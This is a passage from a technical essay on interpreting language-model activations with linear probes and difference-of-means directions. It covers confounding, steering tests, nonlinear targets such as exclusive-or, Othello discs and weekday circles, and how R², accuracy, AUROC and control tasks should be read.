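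The chain-of-thought data probably have the same problem. Activations from early in a chain are more often recovering than later ones, so the difference of means includes part of the difference between early and late tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes that could use only the success rate at each position. These had an average AUROC of about 0.55 for LLaMA, far below 0.84. This is good evidence that position contributes little to the scores, but it doesn't measure how much of δ reflects position.

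If the researcher has labels for z, one remedy is to regress each activation coordinate on y and z together. When the contributions of y and z add, the coefficients for y recover a. Balancing the prompts, so that z has the same distribution in both classes, has the same effect. Neither method corrects for a correlated property that the researcher hasn't thought of.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report a case in which differences of means seem to mix several concepts. They added short framings to questions to suggest different situations to a model, for example by telling it that its answer would be scored or that a friend was asking casually. They studied six such contrasts, including perceived risk, effort and the expertise of the audience, with 200 pairs of prompts for each. In five models, one principal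 component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in the differences of means. The weights of logistic probes for the six contrasts were nearly perpendicular to one another, with absolute cosines of at most 0.25. Li and colleagues conclude that the differences of means share a signal that the prompt has been modified, while the probes isolate the individual concepts.

The shared component is a reason to be cautious about δ, though it is unclear what the component represents. Both prompts in a pair had a framing, so a signal that the prompt had been modified should mostly cancel. The component could instead reflect formality, the length of the framing, or a few coordinates with very large values.

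The nearly perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than they look. Each probe had 320 training examples, and weights fitted mostly to noise in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular whatever the concepts are. In the smallest model, where the probe for one contrast did no better than chance and another was only 55% accurate, all the cosines were below 0.08. Each probe also came from the layer where it was most accurate, so some of the cosines apparently compare vectors from different layers. A fairer test would be to train two probes for the same contrast on separate prompts and check that their cosine is much higher than the cosine between probes for different contrasts.

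Weights may also be more trustworthy than Haufe and colleagues' examples suggest. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, thought those examples were special because the signals were weak compared with the noise. They divided real recordings from 38 electrodes in one resting patient's brain into two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that received it, then trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and widespread.

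But a stronger signal doesn't generally bring the direction of the weights closer to δ. Multiplying δ by ten multiplies Fisher's discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹δ, by ten and leaves its direction unchanged. The classifiers in the simulations behaved differently because they had about 38,000 features and only 116 trials. One of them was a support vector machine, which is fitted to leave a large gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. When the classes are far apart, turning the weights away from δ to cancel noise narrows this gap overall.

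The reassurance therefore applies mainly to classifiers of this kind on well-separated classes. In the language models above, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes had weights far from their patterns, and Sadeghi and Becker's best probes were far from δ. A researcher can check a particular probe by computing the cosine between w and δ.

### What a causal reading needs

Both vectors come from activations and labels, and neither contains any information about the layers that follow. Suppose we add a small vector u to h and measure some behaviour, such as the log-odds of the answer "True". The change is approximately g·u, where g is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to h. The side effect on neutral text grows with the square of the push, roughly as uᵀFu/2, where F is a d × d table of how sensitive the model's other predictions are to changes in h. For a fixed side effect, the best small push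 is

u ∝ F⁻¹g.

The labels don't appear in this formula, and g and F don't appear in the formulas for w or δ. If δ often steers well, this is presumably because training has adapted later layers to the ways activations usually vary. That δ steers well is a finding about particular networks, and it can fail to hold, as it did for Gemma's δ once the instruction was gone.

A steering experiment therefore has to compare the chosen vector with other vectors, including random ones, at the same level of side effects. Sadeghi and Becker did this in a separate experiment that pushed models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering along δ raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. The best probe direction raised them by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly weaker only in LLaMA. Random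 directions raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, an increase that almost any disturbance would produce.

A failure to steer is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues could detect the framing for audience expertise almost perfectly in their larger Qwen models, but adding the probe's weights had little effect. They infer that the models encode the audience without acting on it, but the same models clearly did act on it when the framing was in the prompt. The largest wrote answers 1.85 times as long for a PhD researcher as for a five-year-old. The weights may have been the wrong displacement. Steering may also have failed because the test used school mathematics problems, whereas the audience framings had been attached to general-knowledge questions. Comparing the weights with δ on the original questions would help to separate these explanations.

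Even if adding a vector along a direction changes the output as expected, this doesn't show that the network uses that direction in ordinary operation. Adding a large vector can produce activations that no prompt would, and later layers may respond to them in unusual ways. A more direct test uses a matched pair of prompts, one containing a true statement and the other a false one. The researcher takes the activation for the false statement and replaces only its component along the proposed direction with the component from the true statement. If the network represents truth along that direction, the output should change as it would if the prompt contained the true statement, while answers about the statement's topic or length stay the same.

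The researcher should also remove the variation along the direction and check whether the behaviour still depends on truth. If it does, the network has another way of reaching the same answer.

A direction that passes a test on average may still fail on individual inputs. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from its recovering and failed activations, then turned the last activation of the direct prompt to point along it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. This method can't be used to answer new questions, because sorting the activations requires the correct answers. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without intervention. The averaged vector wasn't exactly a difference of means, since they subtracted only half of each failed mean, and turning an activation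 all the way overwrites whatever else its direction encoded. Still, averaging removed whatever made the individual directions work, even though the difference of means for each task was stable across folds, with a cosine of 0.99.

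## Targets that are nonlinear functions of what the network encodes

When a linear probe fails and a more flexible one succeeds, researchers often say that the network represents the property nonlinearly. That description covers quite different situations:

- The network encodes a quantity linearly, but the target is a nonlinear function of that quantity. For example, one coordinate might record temperature while the label says whether the temperature is close to 20 degrees.
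- The network encodes the quantity itself along a curve, as when it arranges the days of the week in a circle.
- The researcher transforms the target before fitting, for example by taking the logarithm of a city's population.

In all of these cases, least squares returns the best linear approximation to the conditional mean of the target, but the remedies differ. If the target is a nonlinear function of an encoded quantity, the remedy is a different label. If the encoding is curved, the probe may need several directions, and if the transformation was badly chosen, the remedy is another scale.

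It isn't always clear whether the nonlinearity comes from the target or the encoding. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. The activations and labels are the same under both descriptions, so only evidence about what later layers compute could favour one of them.

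### Exclusive-or

The simplest target that defeats a linear probe depends on whether two things agree. Let h₁ and h₂ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. (Logicians call the opposite label, which is 1 when they differ, exclusive-or.) Then y = (1 + h₁h₂)/2, and since h₁² = 1,

Cov(h₁, y) = E[h₁·h₁h₂]/2 = E[h₂]/2 = 0.

The same is true for h₂, so both weights are zero. The probe predicts 0.5 for every example and its accuracy is 50%. But the product h₁h₂ determines y. If we add this product as a third coordinate, it gets a weight of 0.5 and R² is 1.

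Both classes have an average activation of zero, so by the LEACE theorem no linear probe can beat a constant under any convex loss. Every linear score also has an AUROC of 0.5, because each class is symmetric around zero. A linear probe can still beat a constant on accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. The rule "answer 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 1" is right for three of the four combinations, or 75% of examples. Least squares and logistic regression don't find this rule because they minimize convex losses.

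The zero weights depend on how often each coordinate takes each value. If h₁ has mean a₁ and h₂ has mean a₂, then Cov(h₁, y) is a₂(1 − a₁²)/2 and the variance of h₁ is 1 − a₁². The weights are therefore

w = (a₂/2, a₁/2),

which is half of what we found for y = h₁h₂ with normal coordinates. The labelling rule is the same in every row of this table:

| Share with h₁ = 1 | Share with h₂ = 1 | Weights | Accuracy | R² |
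|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (0, 0) | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | (0, 0.3) | 80% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 50% | (0, −0.3) | 80% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 80% | (0.3, 0.3) | 96% | 0.53 |

In the second row, h₁ is usually 1, so agreeing with h₁ usually means that h₂ is 1, and the probe puts weight on h₂. A researcher with these prompts could cite the probe's 80% accuracy and report that the network represents the property along h₂. A researcher with the prompts in the third row would find the opposite direction. Balancing the labels doesn't prevent this, since exactly half of the labels are 1 in each of the first three rows. Held-out examples from the same mix wouldn't reveal the problem.

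### The colour of an Othello disc

The best-known case is the Othello experiments, in which new labels made a linear probe succeed. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

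They then trained softmax probes, which extend logistic regression to more than two classes, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, but probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7%. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe had error rates of at least 25%, so the nonlinear probes weren't simply working out the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way".

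With colour labels, linear probes reached 75.0% accuracy and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. Nanda and colleagues instead used the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes reached 99.6%.

The colour labels are an example of the agreement problem. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let r be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A disc is black when t and r agree. The weight on r is half the average of t, by the formula above, and this is close to zero because the players alternate.

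On black's turns, t = 1 and y = (1 + r)/2, an exact linear function of r. On white's turns, y = (1 − r)/2, so the weight has the opposite sign. Nanda reports this pattern in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A linear colour probe fitted only to odd or only to even moves was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other moves once its output was flipped. Pooling all the moves makes the two sets of weights cancel.

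An accuracy of 75% doesn't show that the linear colour probes found anything about colour, because about 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right 76% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on a record of which player had placed each disc, with no information about flips. It was 80% accurate, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe.

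Intervention experiments hadn't settled whether the representation was linear. Li and colleagues had edited activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe output a different board. The network's predicted moves then fitted the new board with an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by adding a multiple of a linear probe's weights at each layer. An edit through a nonlinear probe can work even if the probe only combines two linearly encoded quantities, t and r, as Nanda suspects Li's probe did.

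Nanda adds that people disagreed about this beforehand. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from a linear representation, while Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

Changing labels until a linear probe succeeds is risky, because a researcher with enough freedom could define the label as the sign of some coordinate and get a perfect score. The relative labels are more convincing because one simple rule covers all 64 squares and fits the task, in which the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, that attend only to "my" moves or only to "your" moves.

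Later studies have mostly built on the relative labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that probe accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the later ones, and that linear probes succeeded even on a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game and report that the models learned very similar board features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes ignore some of the game's structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts.

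### Nonlinear functions that the network has already computed

A nonlinear function of the input can be a linear function of the activations, if an earlier layer has computed it. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) looked for this in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it tables in which the target was a·b + c and fitted linear probes for a·b. The probes did best in the middle layers, with R² rising sharply at layer 6 and dropping at the last layer.

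A linear probe can reach a high R² for a product even if the network encodes only the inputs. If a and b are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best linear function of them has an R² of 0.86 for their product, though this falls to zero if they are spread between −1 and 1. The sharp rise at layer 6 is better evidence that the network computes the product, because the inputs are available from the start.

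Gupta and colleagues also probed for the coefficients of linear relationships. The probes did poorly on activations pooled from separate tables, but did well when the researchers merged the tables into one and added a column marking which coefficients applied. The researchers suspect that the successful probes detected which set of coefficients was in use, not the coefficients' numerical values. A linear probe can then output the right number for each set, much as a latitude probe could output a latitude for each country.

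If a network has computed the exclusive-or of two properties, a probe for one of them can fail on prompts unlike its training data. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are each 0 or 1, and a researcher trains a probe for v₁ on prompts where v₂ is always 0. On those prompts the exclusive-or of v₁ and v₂ equals v₁, so the probe could use either. When v₂ is 1, the exclusive-or is the opposite of v₁, so a probe that relied on it would misclassify those prompts.

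*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a reason why such probes may still generalise. In a small network trained on logical functions of its inputs, both v₁ and the exclusive-or could be read linearly from the total outputs of four groups of neurons. But the weight vector given for the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long as the one for v₁, so a ridge penalty on it would be almost six times as large. A penalised probe would therefore favour v₁. This result is from one toy model, and in another network the exclusive-or could have the shorter weight vector.

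### Transforming a numerical target

Researchers have to choose a scale for numerical targets. If they replace y by g(y), where g might be the logarithm, the least squares weights become

w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, g(y)),

and the fit is the best linear approximation to E[g(y)|h]. In general this isn't g applied to the fit for y, unless g only shifts and rescales the target.

For example, let log y = h + ε, where h and ε are independent and standard normal. The best linear fit to log y is h, with an R² of 0.5. The best linear fit to y is 2.72(1 + h), with an R² of 0.16. This second fit is negative for the 16% of inputs where h is below −1, so we can't take its logarithm there. Exponentiating the fit to log y doesn't give the mean of y either. It gives e^h, which is the median of y at each h, while the mean is e^(h + 0.5), which is 1.65 times as large.

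The two R² values are shares of the variance of different targets, so the higher one doesn't show that the network uses a logarithmic scale. A few extremely large values of y can lower R² on the raw scale whichever scale the network uses. It is more informative to plot the average target against the probe's output on held-out examples, once for each scale, and see which plot is straighter.

Changing the target's scale can also change the direction of w. If the target depends on one direction and the activations are elliptically distributed, probes on both scales recover that direction. But suppose a researcher probes for the size of a number, and the activations for 1, 10 and 1,000 form tight clusters at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the raw scale the weights are (9, 999), so the probe depends almost entirely on h₂. With base-10 logarithms they are (1, 3). Both probes fit perfectly, so we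 can't use R² to choose between the scales.

Gurnee and Tegmark used raw scales for their place and time probes. In one of their datasets, the target is the year of death of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. On this scale, an error of 50 years counts the same for Cleopatra as for Carl Sagan. If the target were the logarithm of the number of years before 2025, the same error would count far more for Sagan. A network trained on modern text could well separate recent dates more finely than ancient ones, as the log scale does, even if a historian might prefer the raw scale.

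Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few principal components and gradually added more. The rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R², which hints at a mismatch of scale. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be perfect even when the relation is curved. In the example above without the noise, where y = e^h, the rank correlation is 1 and R² is 0.58. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the models represent space and time explicitly, but that a probe needs more parameters to convert the model's coordinates into literal ones. A curved scale would explain this. But they also noticed that the leading components separated types of entity, such as cities and natural landmarks, which could have lowered R² even without a curved scale.

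They also withheld whole centuries of historical figures from the fitting data. For the largest model, their error measure rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, much less than for withheld countries. The probe therefore probably doesn't just assign a date to each century, although a model could still have features for periods that cross century boundaries.

Splitting a numerical target into "high" and "low" also transforms it. The fit then approximates the probability that the target exceeds the cutoff, and if the relation is curved, different cutoffs can give different directions.

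### Days of the week

Suppose that the activations for the seven days lie at equal angles on a circle in two coordinates. If a researcher numbers the days from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7 and fits a linear probe, R² is 0.66. The predictions are:

| Day | Number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 3.0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1.8 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 2.2 |
| Thursday | 4 | 4.0 |
| Friday | 5 | 5.8 |
| Saturday | 6 | 6.2 |
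| Sunday | 7 | 5.0 |

The probe puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday, because Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are the furthest apart. The direction of w depends on which day is numbered 1. Numbering from Sunday instead of Monday rotates w by 51 degrees but leaves R² unchanged.

A weekend label would seem perfectly linear on the same circle because a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

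The remedy is to fit two targets, the sine and the cosine of each day's angle. These targets work because the network encodes the days on a circle, which makes both exact linear functions of the activation. Together, the two outputs determine the angle and therefore the day.

However, a good fit to the sine and cosine doesn't prove that the encoding is a circle. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so the average activations for the seven days can easily span six dimensions. A linear function can then fit any seven values, including the numbers 1 to 7 or seven random numbers. A stricter test is to fit the sine and cosine on five of the days and check whether the fit predicts the correct angles for the other two.

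*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that can't be split into separate one-dimensional ones, and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Its experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Saturday. The paper also reports that the circles represent time as continuous, so positions between two days would have a meaning.

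*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions this continuous reading. In ordinary text, activations for weekdays often fall in the gaps between the seven points. They might have moved around the ring, or the preceding text might have shifted them in some other way. To distinguish these explanations, the study took 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced only that word with each of the seven days in turn. If the context shifts all seven variants together, an activation that seems to lie between Tuesday and Wednesday may be a displaced Tuesday. A probe fitted to the sine and cosine would give it an intermediate angle whether it had moved around the ring or been displaced in this way.

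### Curved encodings that a linear probe reads perfectly

A curved encoding doesn't always make m(h) nonlinear. Suppose a network encodes a standard normal quantity z as h = (z, 3z²). The activations lie on a parabola, but a linear probe for z has weights (1, 0) and an R² of 1, because the first coordinate is z.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the activations' variance a linear function of the quantity explains. In the parabola example, the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 18, and z is uncorrelated with the second, so the reverse R² is 1/19, or about 5%.

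They tested this on small networks that received two numbers scrambled into 256 random cosine waves. Even in an untrained network, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly once the network had about 100 output features, but the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. In networks with 1,024 features trained to make the numbers linearly readable, the reverse R² was 0.78, or 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. The ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases. Pretrained vision models showed more structure on the same measures than a random network, but much less than they would if the probed properties dominated the activations.

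A low reverse R² doesn't prove that an encoding is curved, because activations also vary with everything else the network encodes. In a language model, even a perfectly linear encoding of truth might explain only a tiny share of the variance in activations.

Curvature still matters for steering. In the parabola example, an input with z = 0 has activation (0, 0) and an input with z = 2 has activation (2, 12). Adding (2, 0) to the first activation raises the probe's output to 2, but no input produces the resulting activation. Later layers that use the second coordinate would still behave as if z were 0.

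### More than two classes

For a property with several classes, one-hot least squares fits a separate 0/1 target for each class and chooses the class with the largest prediction. This method may never choose one of the classes.

Suppose three equally common classes A, B and C have activations at h = −1, 0 and 1. The fitted predictions are 1/3 − h/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/3 + h/2 for C. A has the largest prediction when h is negative and C does when h is positive, so B can only tie, at exactly h = 0. If the activations in each class are slightly spread out, the probe never predicts B and its accuracy is about 67%, even though the classes don't overlap.

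The flat prediction for B is correct as a linear approximation, because examples outside B have the same average activation as those inside it. A yes-or-no probe for B would have zero weight under squared or logistic loss. But a softmax probe fitted to all three classes can give scores of −10h to A, 5 to B and 10h to C, so that B has the highest score whenever h is between −0.5 and 0.5. One can also keep the least squares fit and assign each example to the class whose average predictions are closest to the predictions for that example.

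The Othello probes avoided this problem because they used softmax. Least-squares probes could have had it if the network had encoded empty squares halfway between "mine" and "yours" on a single axis. But Nanda describes two directions for each square, one that separates "mine" from "yours" and one that separates empty squares from both.

Some targets are properties of pairs of activations, not single ones. Lee and colleagues describe a grammar probe that looks for a linear map that makes the distance between two words' activations match the distance between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The map is linear, but distance is a nonlinear function of the activations, so no single weight vector could replace this probe.

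### What a zero weight vector rules out

If the population least squares weights are zero, every linear function of h is uncorrelated with the target on that distribution of prompts. For a yes-or-no label, this means the two classes have the same mean h, so the LEACE theorem applies and the difference of means gives no direction to steer with.

The activations can still determine the label completely, as in the exclusive-or example. The network may encode a closely related property linearly, as it did with "mine" and "yours". The weights can become large if the probe is refitted on the same network with other prompts in which the relevant features occur more or less often.

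For a numerical target y, zero weights for y don't even imply zero weights for a transformation of y. Suppose y is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when the activation h is 0, and equally likely to be 3 or −3 when h is 1. The average of y is zero in both cases, so a linear probe for y gives h zero weight. But |y| is exactly 1 + 2h, so h determines the size of y while carrying no information about its sign.

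Small weights rule out less than weights of exactly zero, because the length of the weight vector w also depends on the units of the activations, the ridge penalty and the share of mislabelled examples. R² is a better measure, though a low value can result from noise as well as nonlinearity. In a finite sample the fitted weights are almost never exactly zero, so a researcher should compare the probe's held-out score with the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels.

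When a linear probe does no better than chance, comparing the covariances of the two classes can still reveal a difference. In the exclusive-or example, h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 1 among positives and −1 among negatives. One can also add squares and products to the probe. Ten principal components have only 55 of these, though the relevant features may lie outside those components. One can also divide the prompts by some other property and fit a probe to each part. If the weights point in opposite directions, as they did for odd and even moves in Othello, the label probably combines that property with something the network encodes linearly.

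## What accuracy and R² show

Nonlinearity and noise both lower R², and a linear fit alone can't show how much each contributes.

### Noise or nonlinearity

Let h be a single standard normal coordinate and ε be independent standard normal noise. The targets y = h + ε and y = h + (h² − 1)/√2 both have a mean of 0, a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with h. A least-squares fit on h depends only on these values, so both targets have a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.5. No function of h gives a higher R² for the first target, but the second is an exact function of h, so a probe that included h² would have an R² of 1.

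The same problem arises with yes-or-no labels. Suppose h is −1 or 1 equally often, and the label is positive for 10% of the examples at −1 and 90% of those at 1. R² is 0.64, and the remaining 36% of the variance is all noise. If h is instead normally distributed and the label is positive whenever h is above its mean, R² is again 0.64, but the remaining 36% is all due to nonlinearity. Accuracy is 90% in the first case and 100% in the second.

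Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, generated a target equal to x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. A straight line fitted to this data had an R² of −0.008, slightly worse than always predicting the mean, while a small neural network reached 0.976. The input was x itself, not a network's activation. Someone who saw only the line's score could have mistaken the target for pure noise.

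The usual remedy is to fit a flexible probe f to the same activations. On new examples, its mean squared error is

Var(ε) + E[(m(h) − f(h))²].

For the fitted linear probe, the mean squared error is

Var(ε) + Var(η(h)) + estimation error,

where the estimation error is the average squared distance between the fitted linear function and the best linear approximation. If both fits were perfect, the difference would be exactly Var(η(h)). In practice, the difference is too small if the flexible probe misses some of the curvature, and too large if the linear probe is poorly estimated. With 4,096 normal coordinates, 5,000 examples and a linear m(h), an unpenalised linear probe's estimation error is about 4.5 times the noise variance. A well-regularised neural network could easily beat that, even though there is no nonlinearity to find.

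The opposite error is also likely with small datasets. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers to medical exam questions from incorrect ones. Replacing the logistic probe with a network of 128 hidden units raised AUROC by only 0.037 on average, and they conclude that the signal is predominantly linear. But the network had to learn hundreds of thousands of weights from 800 examples, so it could have missed curvature that it would have found with more data.

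A researcher can also fit a linear function to the flexible probe's predictions instead of the labels. The R² of this fit, which Eshbaugh calls the linearity score, estimates how much of the variance of m(h) is linear, with most of the noise removed. For California house prices, the linearity score was 0.70. In predicting the actual prices, a linear function fitted to them had an R² of 0.58 and the network had 0.79. The linear function fitted to the network's predictions predicted the actual prices no better than the one fitted to the prices themselves. The normal equations imply this result, since fitting y and fitting m(h) give the same population weights, though Eshbaugh presents it as a warning.

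With thousands of coordinates, noise is hard to define. Two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation, so if the label is a fixed function of the prompt, h determines it and the noise is zero. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In practice, researchers use "noise" to mean whatever their best probe can't predict with the data they have.

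### R² for a yes-or-no label

For a 0/1 label, there is a simple formula for R². The variance of the label is π(1 − π). The variance of the probe's output is wᵀΣw, and since Σw = π(1 − π)δ, this equals π(1 − π)(δ·w). Dividing one by the other gives

R² = δ·w.

So R² is the difference between the average prediction for positives and the average prediction for negatives. The derivation of Fisher's discriminant gave 1 − δ·w = 1/(1 + π(1 − π)D²), where D² = δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ. Therefore

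R² = π(1 − π)D² / (1 + π(1 − π)D²).

This holds for classes of any shape. With a single coordinate, R² is the square of the point-biserial correlation, which psychologists use to relate a yes-or-no variable to a numerical one, as given in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*.

Accuracy requires more assumptions. If both classes are normal with covariance Σ_W, the scores within each class are also normal, and the class averages are D standard deviations apart. When π is 0.5, the best cutoff is halfway between them and accuracy is Φ(D/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. AUROC is Φ(D/√2) for any π. In this table, π is 0.5, and numerical integration gives the shares of the label's variance that are noise and nonlinearity:

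| D | R² | Noise | Nonlinearity | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 98% | 0.998 |

As the classes move apart, the noise shrinks, but more of the examples lie where m(h) levels off near 0 or 1. At D = 4, a flexible probe could raise R² from 0.80 to 0.93, but it couldn't raise accuracy or AUROC, because no classifier does better than the linear one on these classes. A gap in R² between a least squares probe and a flexible one is therefore poor evidence that a yes-or-no property needs a nonlinear probe, and a gap in AUROC would be better evidence.

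If D stays at 2 but only 5% of the examples are positive, R² falls from 0.50 to 0.16, although the classes are just as far apart. Accuracy at the best cutoff is 96%, but always answering "no" gets 95%. AUROC stays at 0.92 because it compares one positive with one negative, however rare positives are. McGrath and Meyer, in *When effect sizes disagree*, warn psychologists about the same discrepancy, which arises because the correlation, unlike the standardised difference D, depends on how common each group is. Metsämuuronen (2026) notes in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* that converting one into the other as if the groups were equal in size can be badly misleading.

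A high AUROC can also make a detector for rare events look better than it is. In the same example, a cutoff halfway between the class averages finds 84% of the positives, but only 22% of the examples it flags are positive.

The right score depends on the question:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How much of the target's variance does a linear function account for on these prompts? | R² |
| How often are the probe's yes-or-no answers right? | Accuracy, compared with always giving the more common answer |
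| How often are they right if both classes count equally? | Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and on negatives |
| Do positives tend to score higher than negatives? | AUROC |
| How many of the flagged examples are real positives? | Precision, at the share of positives expected in use |
| Can we read the outputs as probabilities? | Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates |

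A probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The least squares line in the three-point example had an AUROC of 1 but misclassified a quarter of the examples at the usual cutoff. The medical probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on the style of text they were trained on, but across models and writing styles their predicted probabilities were off by 0.34 on average. Rescaling the scores using separate examples reduced this to 0.135. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

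### Control tasks and surface baselines

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can solve this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

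| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

A probe can still benefit from memorising words when it is tested on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The flexible probe's lead of 0.1 points could therefore come from memorising words better rather than from a nonlinear encoding of grammar. ELMo's first two layers also rank differently by accuracy and by selectivity. A linear probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4).

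Memorised words still belong in m(h), because the activation does predict the tag. Selectivity bears on whether the network or the probe has grouped words by part of speech, which is a separate question.

Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) described a probe that looked the least selective by this measure and the most selective by others. Its explanation is that a representation can itself contain the information needed for the control task, so success at the task isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a different measure, based on how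 compactly the labels can be encoded given the representations.

Control tasks are still used, but high selectivity doesn't show that a probe has found the target property rather than something correlated with it. The random labels are unrelated to both, so a truth probe that relies on how familiar a statement is would also score far above its control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the target property.

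A control can be more informative if it keeps the suspected shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas suspected that probes on chains of thought could rely on a token's position, so they shuffled labels only among tokens at the same position. This preserved the relation between label and position and broke the others. All 50 probes in their main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen.

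Another safeguard is to train a classifier only on surface features of the prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt and a user message with incompatible instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and one to answer in plain prose. The prompts covered 41 such conflicts, 50 tasks and several styles of wording. From the activation at the last token of the prompt, they predicted which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow. Their best probe used the direction Σ_W⁻¹δ, which is also the least-squares direction, and had a balanced accuracy of 0.97.

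Accuracy was about 0.5 with shuffled labels, but a logistic classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 0.80. The activations therefore added 17 points over that classifier, compared with 47 over shuffled labels. The gap between the probe and the classifier was 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for gpt-oss-20b.

Even 17 points may be too generous, because the baseline adds separate contributions from the type of conflict and the placement of the instructions. If a model prefers prose to JSON but bullets to numbers, whether it follows the system prompt depends on the combination of conflict and placement, which a sum of separate contributions can't capture (exclusive-or is the extreme case). A baseline with a term for each combination would be stricter.

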